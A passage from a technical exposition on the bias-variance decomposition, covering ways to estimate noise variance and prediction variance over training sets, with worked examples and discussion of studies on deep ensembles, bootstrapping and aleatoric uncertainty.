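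*A Unified Bias-Variance Decomposition* keeps three terms for 0-1 loss by letting the noise and variance terms change sign. The noise is the error rate of the best answer, 0.3. The bias is 1 if the most common answer across training sets differs from the best answer, and 0 otherwise. The variance is the share of training sets that lead to an answer other than the most common one. In the second row of the table, the bias is 1 and the variance is 0.3. The variance has a factor of −1 and the noise a factor of −0.4, so the total is −0.12 + 1 − 0.3 = 0.58. The noise factor is negative because most training sets lead to the wrong answer, and noise sometimes makes the observed label match it. With more than two classes, variance reduces the error less, because a departure from one wrong answer may lead to another.

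Variance reduces the error on some inputs and increases it on others, so the average variance doesn't determine its average contribution to the error. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026), a study of how the errors of AI models divide into bias and variance, reports the two terms for 0-1 loss in an appendix. It doesn't use them to calculate its main measure, which compares variance with total error, because the sign of variance's contribution differs between questions.

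James uses two sets of definitions. The "variance" measures how much the predictions differ from one another, and the "variance effect" measures how much those differences change the expected loss. In the second row of the table, the variance is 0.3 and the variance effect is −0.12. Across six data sets, James found a median correlation of 81% between the two, so a method with a high variance usually, but not always, made more errors because of it. Under squared error the two quantities are equal, so one number measures both estimation uncertainty and that uncertainty's share of the error. Under 0-1 loss they can differ, so an analyst has to choose which to report.

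## Estimating the noise variance

The examples so far assumed a value for σ²(x), but an analyst with real data has to estimate it. This requires separating the scatter of outcomes around μ(x) from changes in μ(x) itself. The methods differ mainly in how much they assume about μ. Below, σ² without the x is a noise variance that is the same at every input.

### Repeated outcomes at the same inputs

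If several cases share the same x, they also share μ(x), so their outcomes can differ only because of noise. For two such outcomes, E[(Y₁ − Y₂)²] = 2σ²(x), because the means cancel and the noise variances add. Half the squared difference is therefore an unbiased estimate of σ²(x). With m outcomes at one input, the estimate is the sample variance, which is the sum of squared deviations from their average divided by m − 1. The pooled estimate for several inputs, called pure error, is the total of these sums divided by the total of the corresponding values of m − 1.

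In the straight-line example, the outcomes averaged 0.4, −0.2 and 1.5 at the three inputs. Suppose the individual outcomes were these:

| x | Outcomes | Average | Sum of squared deviations | Sample variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.6, −0.5, 0.9, −0.4 | 0.4 | 3.14 | 1.05 |
| 0 | 0.7, −1.5, −0.6, 0.6 | −0.2 | 3.30 | 1.10 |
| 1 | 2.3, 0.6, 1.9, 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.70 | 0.57 |

Pure error is 8.14/9 = 0.904, and its expectation is the true noise variance, 1. The calculation doesn't use the fitted line or any other model. If the true mean at x = 1 were 200 instead of 2, the four outcomes there would all rise by 198 and pure error would stay at 0.904.

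Pure error estimates σ² imprecisely. If the noise is normal, an estimate with 9 degrees of freedom (the divisor) has a standard deviation of √(2/9)σ² ≈ 0.47σ², and 95% of training sets would give an estimate between 0.30σ² and 2.11σ². Reducing the standard deviation to 0.1σ² takes 200 degrees of freedom. An analyst who suspects that the noise differs between inputs needs about 200 at each input for the same precision.

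The repeats must also be independent cases with the same x, not repeated measurements of one case. In the earlier example with an unrecorded variable, Y = X + Z + ε and the noise variance given X was 2. Two measurements of the same patient share that patient's Z, so half their squared difference averages only 1. This estimate includes measurement error but omits the variation in Z between patients with the same x.

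### Differences between neighbours

With a continuous input, exact repeats are rare. If μ changes slowly, though, two cases with nearly equal x have nearly equal means and can stand in for a repeat. Sort the cases by x and average half the squared difference between each outcome and the next:

σ̂² = Σ (Yᵢ₊₁ − Yᵢ)² / (2(n − 1))

The sum runs over the n − 1 neighbouring pairs. The means no longer cancel exactly, so the expectation is

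E[σ̂²] = σ² + Σ (μ(xᵢ₊₁) − μ(xᵢ))² / (2(n − 1))

The extra term can't be negative, so this estimate is too high on average unless μ is flat. If μ changes by at most L per unit of x and no gap between neighbours exceeds h, the excess is at most L²h²/2.

If the analyst had spread the twelve observations evenly from −1 to 1 instead of taking four at each of three inputs, the gaps between neighboring inputs would be 2/11. With μ(x) = x + x², the estimate would then have an expectation of 1.038, or 1.0005 with 101 evenly spaced observations. But with one observation at each of −1, 0 and 1, the expectation is 2, twice the true noise variance, because the mean rises by 2 between x = 0 and x = 1.

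Subtracting the average of its two neighbours from each outcome removes any straight-line trend. The difference has variance 1.5σ², so the estimate is the average squared difference divided by 1.5. For the twelve evenly spaced inputs, its expectation is 1.0007. This estimator has less bias than the one based on simple neighbour differences, but more variance. In large samples with normal noise, its variance is about 3.9σ⁴/n, compared with 3σ⁴/n for simple differences and 2σ⁴/n when μ is known.

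The method works poorly with many inputs because near neighbours become scarce. If 10,000 cases fill a cube with sides of length 1, the typical spacing is roughly 10,000^(−1/d), where d is the number of inputs. This spacing is 0.0001 for one input but about 0.4 for ten, and μ can change a lot when every input moves by 40% of its range.

### Residuals from a fitted model

A fitted model replaces the neighbours with its own prediction, so this approach works with any number of inputs. It requires the model to be right. For least squares with constant noise variance, the expected square of a training residual Yᵢ − f̂(xᵢ) is

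σ² − Var(f̂(xᵢ)) + (f̄(xᵢ) − μ(xᵢ))²

The minus sign is there because each outcome pulls the fitted line toward itself, which lowered the training error at x = 1 to 0.903 in the straight-line example.

Over all twelve observations, the noise terms add up to 12, the variances to 2 and the squared biases to 4 × (1/9 + 4/9 + 1/9) = 2.667. The variances always add up to σ² times the number of fitted coefficients, p, which is why textbooks divide the sum of squared residuals by n − p instead of n. Here the expected sum of squared residuals is 12 − 2 + 2.667 = 12.667, and dividing by 10 gives an expected variance estimate of 1.267. If the true function were a straight line, this would be 1. The excess of 0.267 is squared bias included in the noise estimate.

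For the twelve outcomes above, the sum of squared residuals is 11.667, so the residual variance is 1.167, against a pure error of 0.904. The classical lack-of-fit test compares these two figures. More data of the same kind wouldn't remove the excess, since with thousands of observations at each input the residual variance would settle at 1.222. Fitting a quadratic curve would remove it, because a quadratic passes through all three averages. Its residuals are the deviations from those averages, and with three coefficients the divisor is 9, so its residual variance equals the pure error.

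Residuals on new outcomes avoid the shrinkage but include the variance of the fitted prediction as well as the squared bias.

| Estimate, for the straight line | Expected value | Composition |
|---|---|---|
| Pure error | 1 | noise |
| Average squared training residual (divisor 12) | 1.056 | noise − 0.167 variance + 0.222 squared bias |
| Residual variance (divisor 10) | 1.267 | noise + 0.267 from squared bias |
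| Average squared error on new outcomes | 1.389 | noise + 0.167 variance + 0.222 squared bias |

A model's average squared error on new outcomes is a poor estimate of the noise variance but a useful upper bound. No model has an expected squared error below the average noise variance, so if a model's average squared error is 1.389 on a large set of new cases, the average noise variance for such cases is at most about 1.389.

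### A second output for the variance

A single residual variance can't show how the noise changes with x. A common solution in machine learning is a neural network with two outputs, a mean f̂(x) and a variance v(x). Training minimises the Gaussian negative log-likelihood, which for one case is, apart from a constant,

(Y − f̂(x))² / (2v(x)) + ½ log v(x)

The first part penalises a variance that is small compared with the squared error, and the second part penalises a large variance. Many packages report v(x), or its average over several networks, as the aleatoric uncertainty.

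To find what v(x) estimates, hold the mean prediction fixed and average the loss over new outcomes at x. Write A for the expected squared error, E[(Y − f̂(x))² | x]. The expected loss is A/(2v) + ½ log v, and its slope with respect to v is

−A/(2v²) + 1/(2v)

The slope is negative when v is below A and positive when v is above it, so the best value is v = A. By the first step of the decomposition, the best variance output is therefore

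v*(x) = σ²(x) + (μ(x) − f̂(x))²

Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2023) derived this for constant noise variance in *One step closer to unbiased aleatoric uncertainty estimation*, and Jiménez and colleagues give the form for each x in an appendix. The corresponding formula in Jiménez and colleagues' main text has the observed outcome where μ(x) should be, which would count the noise twice. The noise doesn't have to be normal, even though the loss comes from the normal distribution.

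For the analyst who predicts 0.567 at x = 0, the best variance output there is 1 + 0.321 = 1.321. At x = 1, the line gives 1.117 but the true mean is 2, so the best output is 1.780. At x = −1, the line is almost exactly right, and the best output is 1.000. The noise variance is 1 at all three inputs, so the apparent pattern in the noise comes entirely from errors in the line. Averaged over training sets, v*(x) equals the total expected squared error at x, so the target of a figure that packages call aleatoric includes all three terms of the decomposition.

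*Using Heteroscedastic Regression to Identify Model Bias*, an anonymous, undated draft, tested the result directly. It fixed the mean prediction at 2x and trained a separate network on 2,000 points to predict the variance. In one test the outcomes had no noise, but for x between 2 and 3 they lay x + 1 above the fixed prediction. The variance network learned the squared gap there, which is 12.25 at x = 2.5. In other tests it learned the noise variance, or the sum of the noise variance and the squared bias. The draft presents this as an advantage because a high variance output can reveal where a model fits badly, but the analyst needs some other reason to think the noise there is low.

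Networks usually learn the mean and variance outputs together, which can make errors in the mean last longer. The derivative of the loss with respect to f̂(x) is −(Y − f̂(x))/v(x), so an error of a given size changes the mean prediction by only a hundredth as much when the variance output is 100 as when it is 1. If the network fits a region badly at first, its variance output there can rise, which slows the correction of the mean.

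Jiménez and colleagues show the effect with a deep ensemble (a set of networks trained on the same data from different random starts), one of eight methods they compare. Their test function oscillates rapidly at low x and is almost flat at high x. The noise variance is x⁴, so it is below 0.026 wherever x is below 0.4. In that region the networks missed the oscillations, and their variance output was far above the true noise variance. The overestimate persisted as the training set grew from 50 to 500 cases. Jiménez and colleagues add that fitting the mean before the variance, as some researchers recommend, may improve the mean but does not change what the variance output estimates.

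Zhang and colleagues propose a partial correction. Their method also estimates a noise value for every training case, under the constraint that these values average zero and have unit variance after scaling. In large samples, the resulting estimate is the noise variance plus the *variance* of the gap between μ(x) and f̂(x) across cases, whereas the usual method adds the average *square* of the gap. The correction therefore removes an error that is the same for every case, as when a model always predicts 0.5 too low. It does not improve the estimate for the straight line, because the residuals from a least-squares line with an intercept already average zero. Zhang and colleagues also describe a version that applies the constraint within segments of the data. If each segment held a single input, that version would remove the bias at each input, but it would depend on repeated outcomes, as pure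 error does.

### When the mean follows the training data too closely

The derivation of v*(x) assumed new outcomes, but the variance output is usually fitted to the same cases as the mean. If the mean overfits those cases, the residuals shrink, and so does the variance output.

When a correct linear regression model with p coefficients is fitted to n observations, the average squared training residual underestimates the noise variance σ². Its expectation is σ²(1 − p/n), while the expected squared error on new outcomes at the same inputs is σ²(1 + p/n). With twelve observations and six coefficients, these are 0.5σ² and 1.5σ². A variance output that is constant across inputs and trained on those residuals would therefore average half the noise variance and a third of the expected squared error on new outcomes. With twelve distinct inputs and twelve coefficients, the model passes through every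 outcome, and the loss falls without limit as the variance output approaches zero.

Dividing by n − p corrects for this shrinkage in linear regression. The Gaussian negative log-likelihood has no such correction, and for a large neural network there is no agreed number to subtract from n. The shrinkage and the bias can also offset each other, which makes both harder to notice. For the straight line, a constant variance output would average 1 − 0.167 + 0.222 = 1.056, which is close to the true value of 1 only because the shrinkage nearly offsets the bias.

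An analyst can avoid the shrinkage by fitting the variance output on cases not used to fit the mean. But this only recovers v*(x), which still includes the errors of the fitted mean.

### Molecular energies without noise

*Multi-Fidelity Training Reshapes Uncertainty Decomposition in Atomistic Models* (Tolloso, Bacciu and Bonati, 2026) shows both failures in a setting where the true noise is known. Tolloso, Bacciu and Bonati trained networks to predict a molecule's energy from the types and positions of its atoms. The training energies came from quantum-mechanical calculations, which always return the same energy for the same arrangement of atoms. The noise variance is therefore zero, and all of the expected squared error is variance or squared bias.

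Tolloso and colleagues trained networks to output a mean and a variance, using the Gaussian negative log-likelihood as the loss. One group of networks trained for 300 epochs (passes through the training data) on 50,000 energies from a less accurate method that needs less computation, then was fine-tuned for 100 epochs on 5,000 energies from a more accurate method. Another group trained for 300 epochs on only the more accurate energies. Each ensemble had ten networks that differed only in their random seeds, and they repeated the experiment on five splits of the data. They tested the ensembles on new atomic arrangements of molecules seen in training, on molecules absent from training, and on arrangements with higher energies than any in training for the same molecule.

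The "aleatoric" figure, the average of the ten variance outputs, was usually the larger part of the predicted variance. At the end of fine-tuning, the disagreement among the ten networks was 0.26 times the aleatoric figure on unseen molecules and 0.51 times on higher-energy arrangements. None of the uncertainty was irreducible, but a reader who took the labels literally would conclude that two thirds to four fifths of it was.

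During fine-tuning, the same figure also fell one to two orders of magnitude below the squared error on the unseen molecules and the higher-energy arrangements. Tolloso and colleagues measure the mismatch by sorting test cases into 15 bins by predicted variance. In each bin they divide the gap between the average predicted variance and the average squared error by the predicted variance, then average the results. After 100 epochs of fine-tuning, the aleatoric figure had a calibration error of about 80 on unseen molecules and 200 on higher-energy arrangements. If the predicted variance was too small in every bin, a value of 80 means that the squared error averaged about 81 times the predicted variance. Networks trained only on the accurate energies had calibration errors of about 14 and 70 on the same two test sets after 300 epochs.

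The timing is consistent with overfitting. During fine-tuning, the training error kept falling while the error on held-out data barely changed. The calibration error of the aleatoric estimate rose about a hundredfold, even for new arrangements of familiar molecules, but on the training data it stayed below one throughout. Tolloso and colleagues call the shrinking residuals a plausible explanation. They did not test this, for example by resetting the variance output before fine-tuning, so other causes remain possible.

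The ensemble's total predicted variance can be too small only if the variance outputs are too small, so a poor combined prediction cannot be the sole cause. For any set of predictions, the squared error of the average prediction equals the average squared error of the members minus the variance among their predictions. Suppose two networks predict 1 and 3 and the truth is 0. Their squared errors average 5, the variance between their predictions is 1, and the average prediction of 2 has a squared error of 4. If each variance output matched its own network's squared error, the aleatoric figure would be 5 and the total predicted variance 5 + 1 = 6, more than the error of 4.

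The most extreme figures come from the end of training, and a careful user would have stopped earlier. Tolloso and colleagues also selected the epoch with the lowest validation loss for each network, which for fine-tuned networks came after one to three epochs. The aleatoric estimates of these fine-tuned networks had a calibration error of 6.7 on higher-energy arrangements, still poor but far below 200. Rescaling the predicted variances to match errors on the validation set reduced the calibration error of the total variance from 0.43 to 0.15 on low-energy arrangements but raised it from 3.0 to 8.1 on higher-energy ones.

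### Noise or an irregular mean

In the molecular study, the noise was known from physics to be zero. This could not have been determined from the energies alone, because the data contained only one accurate energy for each arrangement.

Two populations with different noise variances can produce samples that no method of analysis can tell apart, however large the samples are. This can happen when the input is continuous, so that no two cases have exactly the same x. In population A, μ(x) is 0 everywhere and each outcome is +1 or −1 with equal chance, so the noise variance is 1. In population B, someone has tossed a coin in advance for every possible x and fixed the outcome there at +1 or −1, so the noise variance is 0 and μ(x) jumps between +1 and −1 from one input to the next. A sample from either population is a list of distinct inputs with a random-looking sequence of +1s and −1s, and the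 two kinds of sample have the same distribution.

A few pairs of repeated observations, each pair taken at the same x, would be enough to tell the two populations apart. The outcomes in a pair always agree in population B but agree only half the time in population A. In population A, the chance that ten pairs would all agree is 1 in 1,024.

Every method except pure error rules out population B by assumption. Neighbour differences assume that μ changes slowly, while residuals and the variance output assume that the fitted model is close to μ. These assumptions are often good. For example, a patient's risk is unlikely to flip between 0 and 1 with each extra gram of body weight. But the molecular energies resemble population B in that they have no noise and their μ is too complicated for the networks to fit exactly.

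### The formal limits

Barber (2020), in *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?*, turned this kind of argument into a theorem about yes-or-no outcomes. The theorem concerns intervals for π(x), the probability of "yes" at a new x. The intervals must contain π(x) at least, say, 90% of the time, on average over new cases. This guarantee must be distribution-free, meaning it holds for every population.

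Suppose π(x) is 0.5 everywhere and no x repeats. Barber's proof constructs a rival population from a very long list of M inputs, with a coin toss fixing each input's outcome at 0 or 1. A sample of n cases plus one new case contains a repeated input with probability at most about n²/M. For a thousand cases and a trillion inputs, that is one in a million, so data from the two populations are almost always indistinguishable. In the rival population, the true chance at each x equals the outcome, so the interval must contain the new outcome 90% of the time. It must therefore do the same in the original population, where the true chance is 0.5.

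Barber also calculates that when the true chance is 0.5 everywhere, such a 90% interval must have an average length of at least 0.9, whatever the sample size. An analyst could achieve the same average length without looking at the data, by reporting the whole range from 0 to 1 nine times out of ten and an empty interval otherwise.

Barber's theorem about the conditional mean also implies that, without repeats or assumptions, data can show that the noise variance is at most some figure but not that it is near that figure. With yes-or-no outcomes, a large test set accurately measures the average squared error of any fixed prediction rule g, in any population, which gives the ceiling on the noise variance described earlier. Suppose an analyst also had a guaranteed floor that came close to the true noise variance whenever the population was simple. Subtracting this floor from the test error would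 limit how far g could be from μ on average. When g was accurate, this would give short intervals for μ(x) that were valid in every population, which Barber's theorem rules out.

In *Distribution-free inference for regression*, Lee and Barber (2021) worked out how much inputs must repeat for guaranteed intervals for the conditional mean to shrink towards zero length. They consider outcomes between 0 and 1 and describe the population by its effective support size M, the number of distinct inputs that account for most cases. The intervals can shrink towards zero if M is much smaller than n², and the shortest achievable length is then proportional to M^(1/4)/n^(1/2). If M is much larger than n², they can't as long as the outcomes are noisy.

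The threshold is n² because a sample contains about n²/(2M) repeated pairs when all M inputs are equally common. A sample of 1,000 from 10,000 possible inputs contains about 50 such pairs, even though it misses about 90% of the inputs. With 100 million possible inputs, the same sample would probably contain none. Lee and Barber's method uses the repeats to check a guessed mean function. At each repeated input, it computes the squared gap between the average outcome and the guess. It then subtracts the sample variance divided by the number of outcomes, which is the amount that noise adds to the squared gap on average. The result is an unbiased estimate of the guess's squared error at that input. Because chance determines which inputs repeat, the result also applies, on average, to inputs missing from the sample.

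When there are only finitely many possible inputs, the problem is routine. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) shows that guaranteed intervals for the mean then shrink to zero length as the sample grows, provided the outcomes have known bounds. The bounds are necessary. Lee and Barber prove that if outcomes can be arbitrarily large, a guaranteed 90% interval must include any given number at least 90% of the time, because a very rare, very large outcome can move the mean without appearing in the sample. Pure error has the same weakness. If one outcome in a million is 10,000 higher than the rest, it adds about 100 to the noise variance, but 99.9% of samples of a thousand cases will not include it.

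Analysts who assume a smooth μ can do better, but only if they know how smooth it is. Lee and Barber note that intervals can then shrink at a known rate as the number of cases, n, grows. If μ can change only by a limited amount per unit of x, the length is proportional to n^(−1/(2+d)) for d inputs. For a million cases, that factor is 0.01 with one input and 0.32 with ten. When the degree of smoothness is unknown, no method can achieve the best rate for every degree of smoothness and keep the guarantee.

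## Estimating the variance over training sets

The variance of f̂(x) measures how much predictions differ across training sets, so an analyst who could draw many training sets could estimate it without knowing μ(x) or σ²(x). Most analysts have only one training set, so they have to estimate the variance from that set or from a simulation.

### What is redrawn

The estimated variance depends on what changes between repetitions. In the straight-line example, only the outcomes changed, and the variance at x = 0 was 0.083. If each analyst also drew the twelve inputs at random, the variance would be larger. With a neural network, the random seed also changes, and it sets the starting weights and the order of the training cases. Each repetition should redo every step that might have turned out differently, including any choice of settings based on the data.

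The law of total variance, which earlier separated the effect of an omitted variable from the remaining noise, also separates the data from the seed:

Var(f̂(x)) = Var(E[f̂(x) | D]) + E[Var(f̂(x) | D)]

The first term, the data variance, is the variance over training sets of the predictions averaged over seeds. The other term, the procedural variance, is the variance over seeds for a fixed training set, averaged over training sets. Jiménez and colleagues use this split, as *A Modern Take on the Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Neural Networks* (2018) did earlier.

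Suppose there are two equally likely training sets and two equally likely seeds. With one training set the seeds give predictions of 2 and 4, and with the other they give 5 and 7. The averages over seeds are 3 and 6, each 1.5 away from their mean, so the data variance is 1.5² = 2.25. Each prediction is 1 away from the average for its training set, so the procedural variance is 1. The variance of all four predictions is the sum of the two, 3.25.

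Many practitioners train M networks on the same data with independent seeds and deploy their average. Averaging divides only the procedural part by M:

Var(average of M networks) = data variance + procedural variance / M

In the example, averaging ten networks reduces the variance from 3.25 to 2.35 but leaves the bias unchanged, since every network shares it. No number of networks reduces the variance below 2.25. The variance estimate must therefore be for the predictor actually deployed, whether that is a single network or an average. The spread among the ten networks is a poor estimate in either case because it measures only the procedural variance, 1, which is smaller than the variance of a single network and, in this example, also smaller than that of the average.

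### The formula for linear regression

Least squares has no random seed, and one fit is enough to estimate the variance of its prediction over training sets. The variance at x is σ²x′(X′X)⁻¹x, so only σ² has to be estimated. For the twelve outcomes in the running example, estimating σ² from pure error gives a variance of 0.904/12 = 0.075 at x = 0, and estimating it from the residual variance gives 1.167/12 = 0.097. The true value is 0.083.

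The formula assumes fixed inputs and the same noise variance everywhere. It also needs the right model if the estimate of σ² comes from residuals. A common alternative, the sandwich estimator, drops these assumptions by using each case's own squared residual in place of a single σ²:

x′(X′X)⁻¹(X′RX)(X′X)⁻¹x

Here R is the diagonal matrix of squared residuals. Each squared residual is a poor estimate on its own, but their weighted sum in the middle of the formula is accurate in large samples.

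The sandwich standard error can be larger or smaller than the classical one. *Models as Approximations, Part I* (Buja, Berk and colleagues, 2014) regresses homelessness on six features of 505 census tracts in Los Angeles. For the share of industrial buildings, the sandwich standard error was 1.84 times the classical one, which makes the variance 3.4 times as large. For median income, it was 0.58 times the classical one. Refitting the regression to 100,000 resampled data sets gave standard errors within 6% of the sandwich ones. The paper warns that the sandwich is sensitive to outliers and can be inefficient when the simple model is right.

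### Retraining on simulated data

Most other models have no such formula, so the analyst has to retrain them. If the population is simulated, generating new training sets takes only computing time. The usual design is a grid of J training sets with m seeds on each.

At a given x, let W be the sample variance of the m predictions from each training set, with divisor m − 1, averaged over training sets. W estimates the procedural variance. Let B be the sample variance of the J training sets' mean predictions. Each mean still contains some seed noise, so the expectation of B is the data variance plus the procedural variance divided by m. B − W/m therefore estimates the data variance.

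Jiménez and colleagues did this for the rapidly oscillating function from the last section. They used 20 training sets and ten seeds per set, for a total of 200 networks at each sample size. Averaged over test inputs, the total variance was 0.041 with 100 training cases and 0.013 with 500. Five times the data cut the variance by a factor of 3.2, whereas the formula for least squares would give a factor of about 5.

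If the averages are roughly normal, the standard deviation of B with twenty training sets is √(2/19) times its expected value, or about a third of it, and extra seeds hardly reduce it. The larger limitation is that the method requires knowing the population. With real data, an analyst can simulate from a fitted mean and an estimated noise variance, but errors in either carry over into the result.

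### Splitting a large data set

A large enough data set can be split into real training sets. Jiménez and colleagues divided 1,206,737 New York taxi trips into 100 disjoint subsets of 12,067 trips each. On each subset, they trained five networks with different seeds to predict the logarithm of trip duration, for a total of 500 networks. This takes less computation than the number of networks suggests, because training 500 networks on a hundredth of the data each processes about as many trips per pass as training five networks on all of it.

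Their results imply a total variance of 0.0129, averaged over test trips, with a procedural part of 0.0096 and a data part of 0.0033. The correction for seed noise matters because, with five seeds, the variance of the subset averages would be about 0.0033 + 0.0096/5 = 0.0052, more than 50% larger than the data variance. If the within-subset variances were computed with a divisor of five instead of four, the procedural part would really be about 0.0120 and the data part only 0.0009.

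These variances are for a network trained on 12,067 trips. An analyst who deploys a network trained on all 1.2 million needs the variance for that larger training set. For least squares, it would be about a hundredth as large. Neural networks follow no such rule, because different starting weights can lead to different solutions even when data are abundant, as Jiménez and colleagues point out. Repeating the estimate with several subset sizes would show how the variance changes with training-set size, but the figure for the full data set would still be an extrapolation.

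### The bootstrap

The bootstrap treats the one available data set as if it were the population. The analyst draws n cases from it with replacement, refits the model, repeats both steps many times and computes the variance of the predictions.

Suppose the prediction at x = 0 is the average of the four outcomes there, 0.7, −1.5, −0.6 and 0.6. The sum of their squared deviations is 3.30, so the bootstrap variance of the average is 3.30/16 = 0.206. The usual estimate, the sample variance divided by four, is 1.10/4 = 0.275, and the true variance is 0.25. The bootstrap estimate is (n − 1)/n times the usual one, a difference that is negligible for large n but not for n = 4.

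The analyst also has to choose between resampling whole cases and resampling residuals. Resampling whole cases redraws the inputs along with the outcomes. Resampling residuals and adding them back to the fitted line keeps the inputs fixed but, as Buja and colleagues point out, treats any curvature the line missed as noise. Of the two, only resampling whole cases estimates the same quantity as the sandwich estimator.

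Another drawback of the bootstrap for neural networks is that each resample leaves out about 37% of the cases, so each network learns from less information than the one the analyst will deploy. Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, avoid this by giving every case a random positive weight. Their reweighted networks were still less accurate than ordinary ones, at 80% compared with 83% on the CIFAR-10 image dataset.

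Separating the data part from the procedural part requires several seeds on each resample, so ten resamples with ten seeds each means training 100 networks. Jiménez and colleagues instead gave each network in their bootstrap ensemble its own resample. On the taxi data, this ensemble's estimate was 0.0082, well below the total of 0.0129 and no higher than the 0.0083 from an ensemble that varied only the seed. Varying the data as well should have raised the estimate. They note that a bootstrap can draw only on cases already in the data set and is approximate in finite samples, but this doesn't explain why the estimate didn't rise.

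### Ensembles that vary only the seed

A deep ensemble needs only M trained networks, which practitioners often already have because they deploy the average of the networks' predictions. All the networks use the same training set, so their spread excludes data variance, the variance due to the choice of training set. This omission matters more when data variance is large relative to the variance from random initialization and other randomness in training.

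Jain and Bates measured variation over training sets on four classification tasks, using the mutual information between the label and the model. This is the entropy of the average predicted distribution minus the average entropy of the individual ones. When predictions differ only a little, it is approximately a rescaled variance. For a binary outcome with probability p, it is about Var/(2p(1 − p)), so a variance of 0.01 gives 0.020 when p is 0.5 and 0.056 when p is 0.9. They prove that the bootstrap estimates it correctly in large samples, provided the model is correctly specified and its parameters are identifiable, but acknowledge that both conditions are doubtful for neural networks.

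They divided the bootstrap estimate into a resampling part and a seed part. The seed part was larger in every task. On average, the resampling part was 0.21 times the seed part for CIFAR-10, 0.42 for news articles, 0.50 for the large image collection ImageNet and 0.55 for photographs of skin lesions. The table below gives these ratios as approximate shares, alongside the taxi results.

| Task | Training cases | Data sets × seeds | Seed part, share of total | Deep ensemble's figure, share of total |
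|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi trips (Jiménez and colleagues) | 12,067 | 100 × 5 | 74% | 64% |
| CIFAR-10 (Jain and Bates) | 50,000 | 10 × 10 | 83% | 78% |
| ImageNet (Jain and Bates) | 1.28 million | 4 × 4 | 67% | 61% |
| Skin lesions (Jain and Bates) | 900 | 10 × 10 | 65% | 54% |
| News articles (Jain and Bates) | 120,000 | 10 × 10 | 70% | 62% |

The measurements in the two papers do not conflict, although their conclusions can sound opposed. In both, training randomness is the larger part of epistemic uncertainty, and a deep ensemble's estimate is between half and four fifths of the total. Jain and Bates conclude that deep ensembles work because they capture this larger part, while Jiménez and colleagues call the ensembles fundamentally incomplete because they miss the data part. Jain and Bates describe the earlier findings of Jiménez and colleagues as similar to their own.

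Neither set of shares is exact. With four seeds on each ImageNet resample, about a quarter of the seed variance remains in the averages and is counted as a data effect. Using plain averages on a B × B grid adds about 1/B to the ratio of data variance to seed variance, so the 0.50 for ImageNet would be nearer 0.25. On the other hand, all of Jain and Bates's resamples come from one data set, and the taxi experiment suggests that bootstrapped networks can understate the data part.

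The deep ensemble may underestimate procedural variance as well as omit data variance. In the simulation with 100 training cases, its estimate averaged 0.007, while data and procedural variance together came to 0.041. Jiménez and colleagues report that procedural variance exceeded data variance at almost every input. If that was true at this sample size, procedural variance was above 0.020 and the ensemble captured only about a third of it. Training length may be one reason. The networks in the reference grid trained for 500 passes through the data, while the settings listed for the ensembles are 50, 250 and 500.

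Jain and Bates suggest that practitioners who want to reduce their uncertainty may gain more from a larger ensemble than from more data. The taxi figures support this for someone deploying a single network, but only up to a point. Averaging ten networks would lower the variance from 0.0129 to 0.0033 + 0.00096 = 0.0043. The data part would then make up 77% of the variance, so adding more networks would help little. The spread, at 0.0083, underestimates the variance of a single network and is about twice the variance of the average of ten.

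### Which kinds of randomness to vary

Procedural randomness has several sources, and their effects are not additive. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports experiments on starting weights, data order and the random alteration of training images. After 64 passes through the data, the standard deviation of test accuracy was 0.160% when all three varied and 0.158% when only the starting weights varied. After four passes, the figures were 0.45% and 0.38%. A small early difference between two networks tends to grow during training, so in a long run any one source is enough to produce nearly all the variation.

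Language models show a similar pattern. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), the loss of a 300-million-parameter model had a standard deviation of 0.0082 when both the starting weights and the data order varied, 0.0076 when only the weights did and 0.0072 when only the order did. If the two sources acted independently, the combined figure would be about 0.0105. Each estimate rests on only five models, so the small differences mean little. *The FID Lottery* (2026) found a similar result for an image generator's quality score, where the observed standard deviation was 0.44 but the separate sources would combine to 0.50 if they were independent. Varying a single source is therefore often enough, but estimating the sources one at a time and adding them can overstate the total variance.

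All these figures describe a score for a whole model, which can vary differently from an individual prediction. *Quantifying Inherent Randomness in Machine Learning Algorithms* (2022) appears to contradict the finding that seeds matter most. It used ten data splits and ten model seeds on bicycle-hire data, and changing the split moved the test error much more than changing the seed did. But each new split also changed the test set, so some of that movement came from easier or harder test cases rather than from changes in f̂(x).

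Conversely, a score can stay the same across training sets even though the predictions vary. Suppose one training set makes the prediction 1 too high at input A and exactly right at input B, while another does the reverse. Both give the same average squared error, but the prediction at each input has a data variance of 0.25.

Yen, Fu and colleagues (2026) found a pattern of this kind in *Diagnosing Epistemic Uncertainty in Neural Operators*. Neural operators are networks whose input and output are whole functions, such as the forces on a system and the resulting solution of a differential equation. They trained about 46,000 of these networks on two problems with exact answers, so there was no noise. For each design, they used 50 training sets and 15 sets of starting weights on one problem, and ten of each on the other.

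They split the variance of the average error over all test functions. The starting weights often explained the largest share, above 80% for one design on the second problem. For another design, more than 60% of the variance came from the interaction between the starting weights and the training set and from other randomness in training. Under the law of total variance, this part also counts as procedural, because it remains when the training set is fixed.

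As that evidence suggests, an ensemble trained on one data set was usually a good guide to the average error. Yen and colleagues used each such ensemble to estimate the level that 80% of all trained models would stay below, and on fine grids most of these estimates were within 10% of the right value. The estimates were much worse for individual test functions. On one fine grid, they were off by more than 10% for 11% of test functions with the best of four designs, and for 65% with the worst. Training sets that were equally good overall led to errors on different functions.

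### Ensembles with shared layers

Some ensembles vary only part of the network. Singh (2026), in *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, examined a model that predicts a four-legged robot's movements so that its controller can train in simulation. The model's designers use disagreement among five predictors as a warning that the simulation may be wrong. The five share most of their layers, and 89% of each predictor's parameters are common to all of them. They can disagree only in how they process the output of the shared layers, and an error in those layers affects all five alike.

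For predictions one step ahead, Singh found that the published model's mean squared error was 174 times the squared error that the spread implied. On held-out data, the ratio was 7.6 for ensembles that Singh trained with the same shared layers and 2.6 for five fully separate networks. The held-out comparison used only four stretches of movement, and the separate networks had 3.5 times as many parameters in total, so the improvement is not due purely to separation.

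A ratio above 1 may reflect noise or squared bias rather than variance the ensemble missed, since squared error includes all three. Singh notes that the spread among members can't estimate a fault in the model they all share. In the published model, the spread still ranked predictions well, with a rank correlation of 0.90 with the actual error over a hundred steps, but it was a poor guide to the size of the error.

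### Variance that comes from the noise

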